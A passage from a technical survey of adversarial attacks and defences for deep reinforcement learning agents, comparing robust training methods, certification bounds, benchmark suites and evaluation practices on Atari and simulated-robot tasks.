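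On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 inputs, the penalty raised the clean return from 5,271 to 6,624 and the return under the strongest attack tested from 884 to 6,074. Simple adversarial training did badly in the same experiments. PPO agents that faced a gradient attack on half their training steps had a clean return of 174 on Hopper, compared with 3,168 for ordinary agents.

### RADIAL and WocaR-RL

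RADIAL (Oikarinen et al., 2021) bounds the training loss under attack. For PPO, it uses the ranges from convex relaxation to build a pessimistic policy. Better-than-average actions get the lowest probability an attack could give them, and the others get the highest.

Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with probability 0.4. Braking is worth 2 points more than the car's average, and accelerating is worth 3 points less. If an attack can shift 0.2 of the probability from braking to accelerating, the pessimistic policy is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1 relative to the average. RADIAL trains the network to raise this value. For DQN, it reduces the overlap between the range of values for the chosen action and the ranges for the other actions.

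Like Robust Sarsa, RADIAL assumes that nobody disturbs the agent after the current step, so at the earlier fork it gives the agent no reason to choose the road over the cliff path. WocaR-RL, a 2022 method, trains a second critic to estimate the value of each action if the attack continues:

$$Q_{wc}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} Q_{wc}(s',a')\Big]$$

The set $A_{adv}(s')$ contains every action that a permitted disturbance could make the agent choose in $s'$. On the cliff path, it includes the step that leads to the fall, so the critic gives the road a higher value. Convex relaxation supplies the set, so the critic can learn about attacks from undisturbed steps, without an adversary. If the relaxation is loose, the set includes actions that no attack could cause, and the critic's estimates are too pessimistic. WocaR-RL also uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty, with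 more weight on states where the choice of action matters most.

### Consistent Q-learning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, ask why ordinary Q-learning isn't already robust. They assume that no permitted disturbance changes which action is best, and call this the consistency assumption. The best action for a false observation is then also the best action for the true state, so the policy that is optimal without an adversary is also optimal with one.

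Real agents only approximate that policy. DQN training reduces the average error in the action values, and values that are accurate on average can still have narrow spikes of error close to almost every state. The agent seldom meets a spike by chance, but an adversary can search for one. Li and colleagues therefore try to reduce the largest error. Their method, CAR-DQN, minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{x'} \Big| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(x_{i+1},a') - Q(x',a_i) \Big|$$

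where $x_{i+1}$ is the undisturbed next observation in record $i$, $\bar{Q}$ is DQN's delayed copy of the network, and the weights $\alpha_i$ emphasise the records with the largest errors. The network must give nearly the right value for every permitted version of an observation. If rewards and transitions vary smoothly, this loss limits the largest error up to an extra term proportional to ε.

The table compares the methods on the Atari game BankHeist with a limit of 1/255. The robust methods all use convex relaxation and start from the same trained network.

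| Training method | Clean return | Return under the stronger of two gradient attacks | Decisions proved unchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,317 | 0 | 0% |
| Smoothness penalty | 1,236 | 1,232 | 99.1% |
| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 98.2% |
| WocaR-RL | 1,315 | 1,312 | 98.7% |
| CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,347 | 97.4% |

The robust methods score nearly the same here. They differ more on RoadRunner, where under attack the penalised agent scored 44,960 and CAR-DQN scored 48,050. The attack reduced the ordinary agent's score from 41,492 to 0.

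Li and colleagues credit the focus on the largest error, but their other tests suggest that the search over disturbed observations matters more. When they kept that search but weighted all records equally, the agent still scored 36,740 on RoadRunner under attack. When trained only on the worst record in each batch, it scored 24,540. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the method to PPO.

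### One theorem behind three penalties

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, derives the smoothness penalty, RADIAL and WocaR-RL from a single theorem that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. The theorem bounds the difference in return between any two policies, using a function $f$ of the state that the user can choose freely. An attacked agent behaves like a second policy, $\pi_{wc}$, so the theorem also bounds the gap $\Delta$ between the clean return and the return under the worst attack.

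| Choice of $f$ | Method it recovers | Upper bound on $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | Smoothness penalty | $\alpha_R\,\mathbb{E}[D_{TV}]$ |
| $V^\pi$ | RADIAL | $-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{wc}}[A^\pi] + \alpha_A\,\mathbb{E}[D_{TV}]$ |
| $-V_{wc}$ | WocaR-RL | $-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[A_{wc}] + 2\alpha_R\,\mathbb{E}[D_{TV}]$ |

The advantage $A^\pi$ is the action value minus the state value, and $A_{wc}$ is its counterpart when the attack continues. The constants are $\alpha_R = 2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $\alpha_A = 2\gamma\max|A^\pi|/(1-\gamma)^2$. The averages are over states the agent visits when not under attack, so experience without attacks is enough to estimate them.

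In RADIAL's bound, the first term measures the harm from worse actions in the states the agent normally visits. The second accounts for those actions leading the agent to other states. On its own, RADIAL ignores the second term, which is a good reason to combine it with the smoothness penalty.

The bound for WocaR-RL is less informative. Its first term equals $-\Delta$, by an identity that the paper uses elsewhere. The bound therefore becomes $\Delta \le -\Delta + 2\alpha_R\,\mathbb{E}[D_{TV}]$, which is the smoothness bound doubled and rearranged. It gives no separate reason to expect the worst-case critic to help, so the support for combining the critic with smoothness regularisation comes from experiments.

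The paper also replaces the usual grid search for the penalty weight $\lambda$. In its RaC (robustness as a constraint) methods, the designer instead sets a tolerance $\eta$, and the estimated gap should stay below a share $\eta$ of the clean return. Training raises $\lambda$ when the gap is too large and lowers it otherwise. RaC-SA uses the smoothness bound, and RaC-Radial uses RADIAL's. A third version, RaC-Mono, requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

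### Adversarial importance sampling

The same researchers also looked for a way to estimate the return under attack without a second critic. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, reuse the episodes that ordinary training has already collected. Their method, Advis, works as follows:

1. The agent plays undisturbed episodes.
2. For each action it took, convex relaxation gives RADIAL's pessimistic probability.
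3. The method divides that probability by the one the agent used, and multiplies these ratios from step to step.
4. It weights each recorded reward by the product so far, which gives an estimate of the return under attack.
5. An extra term in the loss raises this estimate or penalises its distance from the clean return.

Suppose an agent repeatedly takes a good action with probability 0.8, and an attack could cut that to 0.6. The reward after one such action is weighted at 75% of its usual value, and the reward after ten at 5.6%. Over hundreds of steps, most weights shrink towards zero and a few may grow very large, so the estimate becomes very noisy. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode, raises ε gradually and can normalise the weights. Short stretches reduce the noise but limit how far ahead the method can account for an attack.

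The estimates Andam and colleagues use are a pessimistic training signal and may not match the return under any possible attack. Andam and colleagues describe them as unbiased or consistent, meaning correct on average or with enough data, which would be true if the pessimistic probabilities formed a real policy. But RADIAL sets each action's probability separately, so the probabilities need not add up to one.

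### The methods on the same robots

The two September 2026 papers list identical figures for the older methods and use the same limits, training length and attackers. Each agent faced more than 2,000 separately configured attackers. The table gives each agent's clean return, followed by its return against the most damaging attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
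| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL and penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL's critic alone | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL's critic and penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
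| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Adding the smoothness penalty to either RADIAL or WocaR-RL's critic improved the worst result on every task. On Walker2d, it raised the critic's worst result from 185 to 4,444 but lowered its clean return from 6,403 to 4,800. The combination has a higher average return than the critic alone if the worst attack is present in more than about 27% of episodes.

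A RaC method had the best worst-case result on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but it beat the best fixed-weight combination by only 4% to 5%. The tolerance also does not guarantee a limit on the return lost under attack. The RaC-Radial agent on Hopper trained with a tolerance of 20% but lost 43% of its return under attack. The implementation drops one term of the bound, estimates the constants from observed data and caps $\lambda$, so training can end with the constraint violated. A stricter tolerance can make the agent less robust. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 under Robust Sarsa at a tolerance of 20% but 888 at 10%.

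Advis had the best worst-case results on all three tasks in its own paper, but that comparison left out the combined methods. Against these and RaC, it leads only on Hopper. It trained faster than the older penalties, though, taking 1.67 hours rather than 2.2 to 2.5 with similar batch sizes.

Andam and colleagues also found faults in older code. The gradient search in the original penalty code added too little noise early in training, so it could stay near its starting point, where the gradient is zero. The error carried over into later codebases. RADIAL's code used a different loss from the one in its paper, and WocaR-RL's code left out the extra weight on important states. Some published comparisons therefore tested methods that differ from their written descriptions.

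### Certified bounds on actions and returns

As the earlier calculation at $\gamma = 0.99$ showed, bounds like those in the unified account are too loose to certify much.

Convex relaxation can prove the narrower claim that no permitted disturbance changes the agent's action at a given observation. The last column of the BankHeist table reports the share of decisions in the recorded episodes that have such a proof. An attack that changes one of the remaining decisions can lead the agent into states outside those episodes, which the proofs don't cover, so a share of 99% doesn't guarantee 99% of the return.

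Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. Their agent adds random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting. The adversary has an $L_2$ budget $B$ for the whole episode, so the squared sizes of its disturbances may add up to at most $B^2$, and it can adapt to everything that has happened so far. If the noisy agent reaches a given score with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, it reaches that score under attack with probability at least

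$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Repeated episodes give an estimate of $p$, so the certificate holds at a stated level of confidence. For $p$ = 99%, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| $B/\sigma$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed probability | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |

These budgets are small compared with the attacks in most Atari tests. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 gives a change with an $L_2$ size of 0.33, and repeating it over 1,000 steps uses a budget of 10.4. To keep $B/\sigma$ at 1, the agent would have to add noise about ten times the full range from black to white. With noise of 0.2, which leaves the picture recognisable, the same guarantee covers a uniform change of only about a fiftieth of a grey level per pixel.

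*CROP* (2021), a framework from some of the researchers who later produced COPA, certifies both actions and returns. For actions, it averages the agent's $Q$ values over random noise. The best action stays the same under any disturbance with an $L_2$ size below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $\sigma$ = 0.1, $q_1$ = 0.6 and $q_2$ = 0.5, the limit is 0.013, or about 4% of a grey level if the attacker spreads it evenly over an Atari frame.

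CROP offers two methods for bounding the return over a fixed number of steps $H$. One adds noise throughout the episode and treats a limit of $\varepsilon$ per step as a total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, so the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. The other follows every sequence of actions that an attack could cause and reports the lowest total reward. It can give a tighter bound, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with $H$, and the search needs a simulator that can replay each branch.

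### Whether robustness must cost clean return

Zhang and colleagues' counterexample suggests that robustness can require giving up clean return, while the consistency theorem implies that it need not. The two results rest on different assumptions. In the earlier example with two labels, the adversary can make a state look like one that calls for the opposite action. The consistency assumption rules this out. The theorem also covers only false observations, so it does not apply to the two-route example, where the adversary makes a fall more likely. That changes which route is best, and taking the cautious route lowers clean return.

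Li and colleagues argue that their assumption fails in only a tiny share of states in complex tasks. But some failures are unavoidable where states and values vary continuously. If steering left is best in one region and steering right is best in the next, the two are equally good at the border between them. Within ε of that border, a disturbance can change which action looks best. The assumption is plausible for Atari, where pictures change in jumps much larger than 1/255, but a robot balancing a pole crosses such a border constantly.

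Mistakes near a border lose little value if the action values change slowly. If the optimal action values change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between observations, an optimal agent loses at most $2K\varepsilon$ per disturbed decision and at most $2K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over an episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound for an episode is $200K\varepsilon$, which may be negligible or ruinous depending on the task.

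Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, keep the consistency assumption but attribute the conflict to training. They argue that a strong adversary sharply lowers the objective wherever the agent is vulnerable, leaving robust policies separated by deep valleys, so gradient steps get stuck at a robust policy with a low return. In a small two-state example, about a third of the starting policies ended at such a point. Their convergence proof assumes, among other things, that the adversary's problem is locally strongly convex (bowl-shaped near its solution), which neural networks don't guarantee.

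The proposed remedy, BARPO, combines ordinary training with training against an adversary that changes the agent's decision as much as possible, instead of one that minimises the return. BARPO still optimises the return under disturbance, so it is closer to adversarial training than to the penalties above. Each table cell gives the clean return, then the return under the worst of six attacks.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Trained against the strongest adversary | BARPO |
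|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the clean return by 32% to 72%. Much of that loss seems to come from the training procedure, since the PA-ATLA agents described earlier lost at most 12%. Mixing ordinary training into the strongest-adversary version also raised its clean return on HalfCheetah from 1,412 to 4,997, slightly above BARPO's. BARPO's weaker adversary mainly improved robustness, with worst-case returns 8% to 193% higher than the mixed version's.

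BARPO's clean return was 7% below ordinary PPO's on Ant and 20% above it on Hopper. Ordinary PPO therefore doesn't find the best clean policy on Hopper, and may not on the other tasks. The highest clean return these robots can reach is unknown, so comparisons with ordinary PPO can't settle whether an ideal robust agent would have to give up any clean return.

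## Measuring robustness so that methods can be compared

Most of the comparisons so far measured robustness only by the return under the most damaging attack at a single perturbation limit. Researchers also use other measures, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Measures that disagree

Four measures are common:

- The return at a limit, $J(\varepsilon)$, is the average return under a stated attack of size $\varepsilon$.
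- The area under the return curve averages $J(\varepsilon)$ over all limits from 0 to some maximum. Researchers often divide it by the clean return $J(0)$, so that 1 means no loss:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}\,J(0)}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} J(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

- The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share of episodes, for example the worst 10%. EPOpt trains on the same share.
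- The minimum across attacks is the lowest average return that any of several attacks achieves.

In an invented example, agent A has a clean return of 100 and agent B has one of 80. At a limit of 0.05, A earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other, while B earns 70 in every episode.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at ε = 0.05 | 90 | 70 | A |
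| Return at ε = 0.10 | 20 | 60 | B |
| Area up to 0.10, in points | 75 | 70 | A |
| Area divided by clean return | 0.75 | 0.88 | B |
| Worst 10% of episodes at ε = 0.05 | 0 | 70 | B |
| Minimum at ε = 0.05 after adding a second attack | 60 | 65 | B |

Dividing the area by the clean return reverses the order because B's clean return is lower. A designer who knows the largest possible sensor error should look at the return at that error. If one bad episode can destroy the machine, the worst 10% of episodes matter more than any average.

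### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

An attack can show that an agent's worst-case return is no higher than some figure, but the true worst case may be much lower. If the most harmful permitted disturbance would cut the return to 20 but the attack only finds one that cuts it to 70, the reported worst case is 70. A defence can therefore raise the reported figure by making disturbances less harmful or just by making the harmful ones harder to find.

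Suppose a filter rounds every input to one of 16 levels before the agent sees it. The gradient through the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide a gradient attack on the whole system. But a small change can still push an input into the next level. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the defence in mind, could replace the rounding with a smooth approximation or search for such a change by querying the system.

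*Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small study of image and text classifiers, cites Carlini and Wagner's finding that many apparent classifier defences break under adaptive or more thoroughly tuned attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) similarly says that early robust methods in reinforcement learning were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

Tuning matters most for learned attacks, since an attacker with a poor learning rate may learn nothing. Suppose only 1% of attackers, each trained separately, would find an agent's serious flaw. A test with 30 attackers then has a 26% chance of finding it, compared with 39% for 50 attackers and 89% for 216. According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, earlier evaluations used about these numbers. If one paper tests its agent with 30 attackers and another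 uses 216, the first agent can look more robust just because it faced fewer attackers.

### Training 2,328 attackers against each agent

The same September 2026 paper trained three kinds of learned attack separately against each agent it reported. The costs below are for one agent on one task.

| Attack | Settings tried | Attackers (three random seeds per setting) | Training steps per attacker | CPU-hours |
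|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 0.2 or 1 million | 172 |
| Learned adversary, as in ATLA | 200 | 600 | 2 million | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2 million | 935 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | | 1,382 |

The agents trained for 2 million steps, as did most of the attackers. Testing eight methods on three tasks took 33,168 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on a single processor. This excludes training the agents and the extra tests used to choose among them.

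Robust Sarsa, which needs the least computation of the three attacks, did the most damage in 13 of the 24 pairings of method and task, the learned adversary in eight, and PA-AD in three. In Sun and colleagues' earlier comparison, PA-AD was nearly always the strongest attack. The ranking of attacks evidently depends on the agents and on the tuning, so researchers can't choose one attack in advance and treat it as the worst case. On Walker2d, RaC-SA ranks first of the eight methods under Robust Sarsa alone, with a score of 4,858, but fourth when each method is judged by its lowest score across the attacks, with 3,866.

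The protocol scores each attack over 1,000 episodes and reports the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. This figure is stable, but it leaves out the worst quarter of episodes, so an agent that fell over in one episode out of five could appear unaffected by the attack. RaC-Radial scores 4,849 on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa, with a standard deviation of 2,002, which suggests that it did far worse in some episodes.

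The way the reported agent was chosen also favours high scores. The researchers trained many agents per method, dropped those with poor clean returns or poor results against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, and reported the one that did best in the full test. The ATLA paper reports the median agent, which is closer to what a designer would get from one training run.

A method's results also depend on its settings. The reported RaC-SA agents use a tolerance of 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d, the best of three values in each case. On HalfCheetah, lowering the tolerance to 20% reduces the return under the Robust Sarsa attack from 4,802 to 4,435, below the 4,614 of RADIAL with the smoothness penalty. On Walker2d, raising it to 50% reduces the return from 4,858 to 1,679.

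### RRLS: the worst case over a grid

Shared benchmarks remove some of this freedom by fixing the tasks and disturbances. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for dynamics disturbances with six simulated robot tasks. Its uncertainty sets contain either forces on the robot's body, as in RARL, or up to three physical settings that stay fixed for an episode. On HalfCheetah, for example, friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.4), and the masses of the torso and a thigh also vary.

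RRLS tests an agent on an even grid of these settings, running several episodes at each point and reporting the lowest and average return. With ten values per setting, three settings give 1,000 environments. No attacker needs training, so a badly tuned one can't distort the result. However, the grid can miss combinations between its points where the agent does poorly, and it doesn't test settings that change during an episode.

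Zouitine and colleagues trained ten agents per method on five of the tasks. They rescaled the scores so that TD3, an ordinary algorithm for continuous actions, gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no robust training | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Noisy-action training | −0.58 | −0.58 |

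M2TD3 has the best worst-case performance and domain randomisation has the best average performance, as their objectives would suggest. RARL beats ordinary training on one of these measures but does worse on the other. Its worst-case performance is better than domain randomisation's on Ant and HumanoidStandup and worse on the other three tasks, though the paper's text mistakenly reverses this.

Noisy-action training, Tessler and colleagues' method of blending an adversary's action into the agent's, gave lower worst-case performance than ordinary training on every task. In their own tests with DDPG, however, it usually helped when the robot's mass changed, so the benefit may depend on the underlying algorithm or on how far the settings vary.

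The differences between methods are uncertain because they are often smaller than the spread between runs. On HumanoidStandup, the spread for domain randomisation reaches 4.1 on a scale where M2TD3's advantage over TD3 is 1. Rescaling is partly responsible, because it divides scores by the difference between M2TD3 and TD3, which magnifies the noise when that difference is small.

RRLS can also test an agent against the adversary it trained with. On HalfCheetah, the noisy-action agent scored 10,990 this way and the RARL agent scored −74. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these scores because the two adversaries had different powers.

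### Robust-Gymnasium: wide coverage, mostly random noise

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much broader. It has over 60 tasks, including tasks with robot arms, mazes, safety limits and teams of agents. It can disturb the observation, the reward, the action or the environment, at every step or only occasionally. A disturbance can be random noise, an adversary's choice, a change to the robot's own body or a change to its surroundings. The user can apply it during both training and testing, or only during testing.

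The main findings are that current algorithms often perform poorly even when only one element is disturbed, and that noise does more harm when the agent was not trained with it. But PCRPO, an algorithm that learns under safety constraints, did better on Walker2d when trained with some noise than with none.

Little can be learned about attacks from most of these experiments, because the disturbances are random noise or changed settings. ATLA is tested only on robot-arm tasks where objects change place or colour. It was less stable there than a method designed for such changes, but that isn't evidence that it defends poorly against observation attacks.

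The only adversary in the experiments is a language model. At intervals, it receives the agent's observation and the agent's current and previous rewards, and is prompted to revise the observation slightly. It lowered a PPO agent's return on Ant more than uniform noise in the same range did. But Gu and colleagues didn't train it against the agent, and they didn't compare it with a gradient attack or a learned adversary. They used three to five random seeds per experiment.

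Schott and colleagues consider both suites less mature than the tools for testing classifiers. They suggest borrowing from AttackBench, which compares attacks on classifiers under a shared budget of forward and backward passes. For learned attacks, the budget would also have to include training steps.

### RoAd-RL: filters that can do more harm than the attack

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (June 2026) released a library for observation attacks and tested filters that process each observation before the agent sees it. They trained six agents, using DQN, PPO and SAC on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task with eight inputs, and on a highway-driving task with 25.

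The attacks were FGSM, ten-step PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential inputs at each iteration. Six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight filter conditions (including no filter) make 192 configurations. Each ran for 600 episodes (five limits from 0 to 0.05, three seeds per limit and 40 episodes per seed), for a total of 115,200 episodes.

The scores below are areas under the return curve divided by the clean result, all under PGD.

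| Agent | No filter | Moving average | Median | Added noise | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.426 | 1.884 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
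| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

The moving average replaces each observation with the mean of the last three. It raised the LunarLander SAC agent's score from 0.590 to 0.752, the clearest success in the study. On the highway task, it cut the SAC agent's score from about 1.00 to 0.53, although the attack alone had not lowered it. Over all 18 pairings of agent and attack, it raised the score in six, lowered it in nine and made no difference in three, although the abstract states that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance".

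Delay may be one reason for the harm. For a car moving at constant speed, the mean of its last three positions is its position one step ago, and that lag could matter a great deal in traffic.

The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it considered clean. The detector's score for the LunarLander DQN agent is almost the same under all three attacks (−2.018, −2.019 and −2.027), so the damage must come mainly from the detector. Readings change constantly during a descent, and a false alarm would leave the agent steering by an old one. The published table omits the results without an attack, which would have shown the detector's effect directly. It also omits the results for a seventh filter, which clips inputs to a fixed range.

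#### Scores above 1

The LunarLander PPO agent scores up to 1.884, as if attacks improved it. The agent was weak. Its best average reward in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and Mohan and colleagues describe it as close to a random baseline. A disturbance can cause a bad policy to take slightly better actions, and dividing by a small clean return magnifies the gain. Nine extra points give a score of 1.45 if the clean return is 20, but only 1.03 if it is 270. The small divisor also helps explain scores as low as −16.4.

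The highway PPO agent scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and filter, including the two filters that ruined other agents' performance. The most likely explanation is that its actions hardly depend on what it observes. An agent that always brakes would get the same score.

#### How strong the attacks were

The attacks had access to the policy but not to the filter, so none of the filter results come from an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew about the moving average could push a reading the same way for three steps, which would shift the average by the full amount.

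PGD also looks poorly tuned. Against the LunarLander DQN agent, it did less damage than FGSM (0.848 for PGD, 0.793 for FGSM), despite taking ten steps to FGSM's one. Each PGD step is a tenth of the perturbation limit, so an input reaches the limit only if all ten steps push it in the same direction. Raising the loss at the current time step also doesn't necessarily lower the return.

SAC can't be ranked against the other algorithms from these scores, because attacks on SAC had an $L_2$ limit and attacks on the discrete-action agents had an $L_\infty$ limit of the same size. With 25 inputs, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 allows an $L_2$ change of 0.25, five times the highway SAC agent's limit. The area score can also hide a sudden failure. If straight lines join the returns at the five tested limits, an agent that kept its full return up to 0.025 and earned nothing at 0.05 would still score 0.75.

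### What a paper should report

For another group to compare its own method with a published result, the paper needs to give at least:

- the disturbed element, the norm, the limit, the scaling of the inputs and the share of steps attacked
- the clean return and the return under attack in the task's own units, at several limits, with any ratio as an addition
- the result under each attack separately, including random noise, a gradient attack and a learned adversary trained against the finished agent with its defence in place
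- the number of attack settings tried and the training steps for each, which should be equal for all the methods compared
- the number of agents trained, the rule for choosing the reported one and the spread among the rest
- the average over the worst episodes, if a single failure is costly

Two quick checks catch many badly tuned attacks. First, raising the limit on the disturbance should never leave the agent with a clearly higher return, because the attacker could still use the smaller disturbance. Second, a ten-step attack should raise the loss it maximises at least as much as a one-step attack with the same limit does. An attack that fails either check needs more tuning before its result counts in favour of a defence.

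## Which combinations of attack and defence are under-studied

Even a careful test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. One way to look for missing attacks is to combine the criteria of Schott and colleagues, which distinguish two components an attack can alter, two objectives and four methods of computing the attack, giving 16 combinations. The four methods are following gradients, searching by queries, and using a learned adversary either with or without access to the agent's internals.

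### The sixteen cells

The table gives examples from Schott and colleagues' summary of attacks. A dash marks an empty cell.

| Component, objective | Gradient | Query-based | Learned | Learned, with internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, divergence | FGSM, PGD, MAD | Finite differences, fractional state attack | – | – |
| Observation, return | Critic-based attack, SRIMA | – | ATLA's adversary, behaviour imitation | ATN, PA-AD |
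| Dynamics, divergence | Actor-based state attack | – | – | – |
| Dynamics, return | MAS, LAS, critic-based state attack | Obstacles in a path-finder's way | RARL, Env-Search | White-box adversarial policy |

The white-box adversarial policy, from 2022, is a learned adversary that reads the agent's action, value estimates and network activations while it attacks.

The attacks in the survey are spread very unevenly across ten cells. The cell for gradient attacks on observations with a divergence objective contains 22 attacks, 17 of them from image classification, while the cell for dynamics attacks with the same objective contains only one. Part of this imbalance comes from borrowing attacks from image classification, where there are no dynamics to disturb and no return to lower. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises white-box attacks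 for considering only the immediate decision. This is fair for most of the 22, but PA-AD is a white-box attack that plans ahead.

### Which empty cells are real gaps

An empty cell means only that the survey lists no method for that combination. Three of the six empty cells result from how the survey classifies existing methods.

Active Domain Randomization rewards its samplers for changing the agent's behaviour, so it would fill the table cell for learned attacks that target the dynamics and have a divergence objective. Schott and colleagues instead classify its objective as return and put it in a separate row for adversarial domain randomisation, outside the four kinds of computation.

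Behaviour imitation could move to the cell for learned observation attacks with a divergence objective, because its adversary tries to match a target's behaviour. The fit is looser, since the match also depends on which states the agent reaches. The move is defensible only because Schott and colleagues define the divergence objective broadly, allowing a divergence between any two elements of a disturbed step.

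UAP-RL, described in *CIVA* (2026), nearly fits the matching cell with internal access. The attacker uses the agent's gradients to train one disturbance that changes the agent's decisions as much as possible over a set of recorded frames, then adds it to every frame. Schott and colleagues treat such universal disturbances as a way of applying attacks and leave them out of the table. The published procedure starts from a disturbance of zero, so, like MAD, it needs added noise when used with a KL divergence.

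There is little point in studying dynamics attacks that combine a divergence objective, a learned adversary and internal access. An adversary rewarded for changing the agent's decisions would often be rewarded when the agent reacts correctly to the changed state, and access to the agent's activations would help it find more of these cases. If the attacker disturbs actions, the adversary has nothing to learn, because any disturbance of the full permitted size changes the action by the maximum amount.

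The other two cells look like real gaps, although a paper that the survey doesn't list may already fill them.

- **Observation attacks that lower the return by queries alone.** SRIMA goes halfway. It disturbs groups of inputs over several episodes, finds the group that costs the agent the most reward, and then attacks that group with gradients. A full version could learn action values from recordings, as Robust Sarsa does, and query the agent to find the false observation that leads to the worst action. The experiment would compare it with Robust Sarsa and a learned adversary, and count every query and training step.
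- **Dynamics attacks that change the decision by queries alone.** A search by trial can move an object, render the new camera image and record the agent's decision, so it would also work on agents that see pixels. To exclude correct reactions, the experimenter would allow only changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving a parked car on the far side of a barrier. Every changed decision would then be a fault.

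### How much evidence each defence has

A second table rates the evidence on each defence against each attack. "Strong" means that several groups have run tests, including tests with adversaries that learn. "Some" means at least one direct test, usually on few tasks or with weak attackers. "Little" means only indirect evidence or none. A defence that has clearly failed can still be marked "strong", because the marks rate the evidence.

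| Attack | Adversarial training | Regularisation | Certification | Input filtering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on observations | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Learned attack on observations | Strong | Strong | Some | Little | Some |
| Forces, disturbed actions, changed settings | Strong | Some | Small problems only | No use | Little |
| Game opponent | Strong | Little | Little | Some | Little |
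| Observations and actions together | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Corrupted rewards or data, planted triggers | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some |

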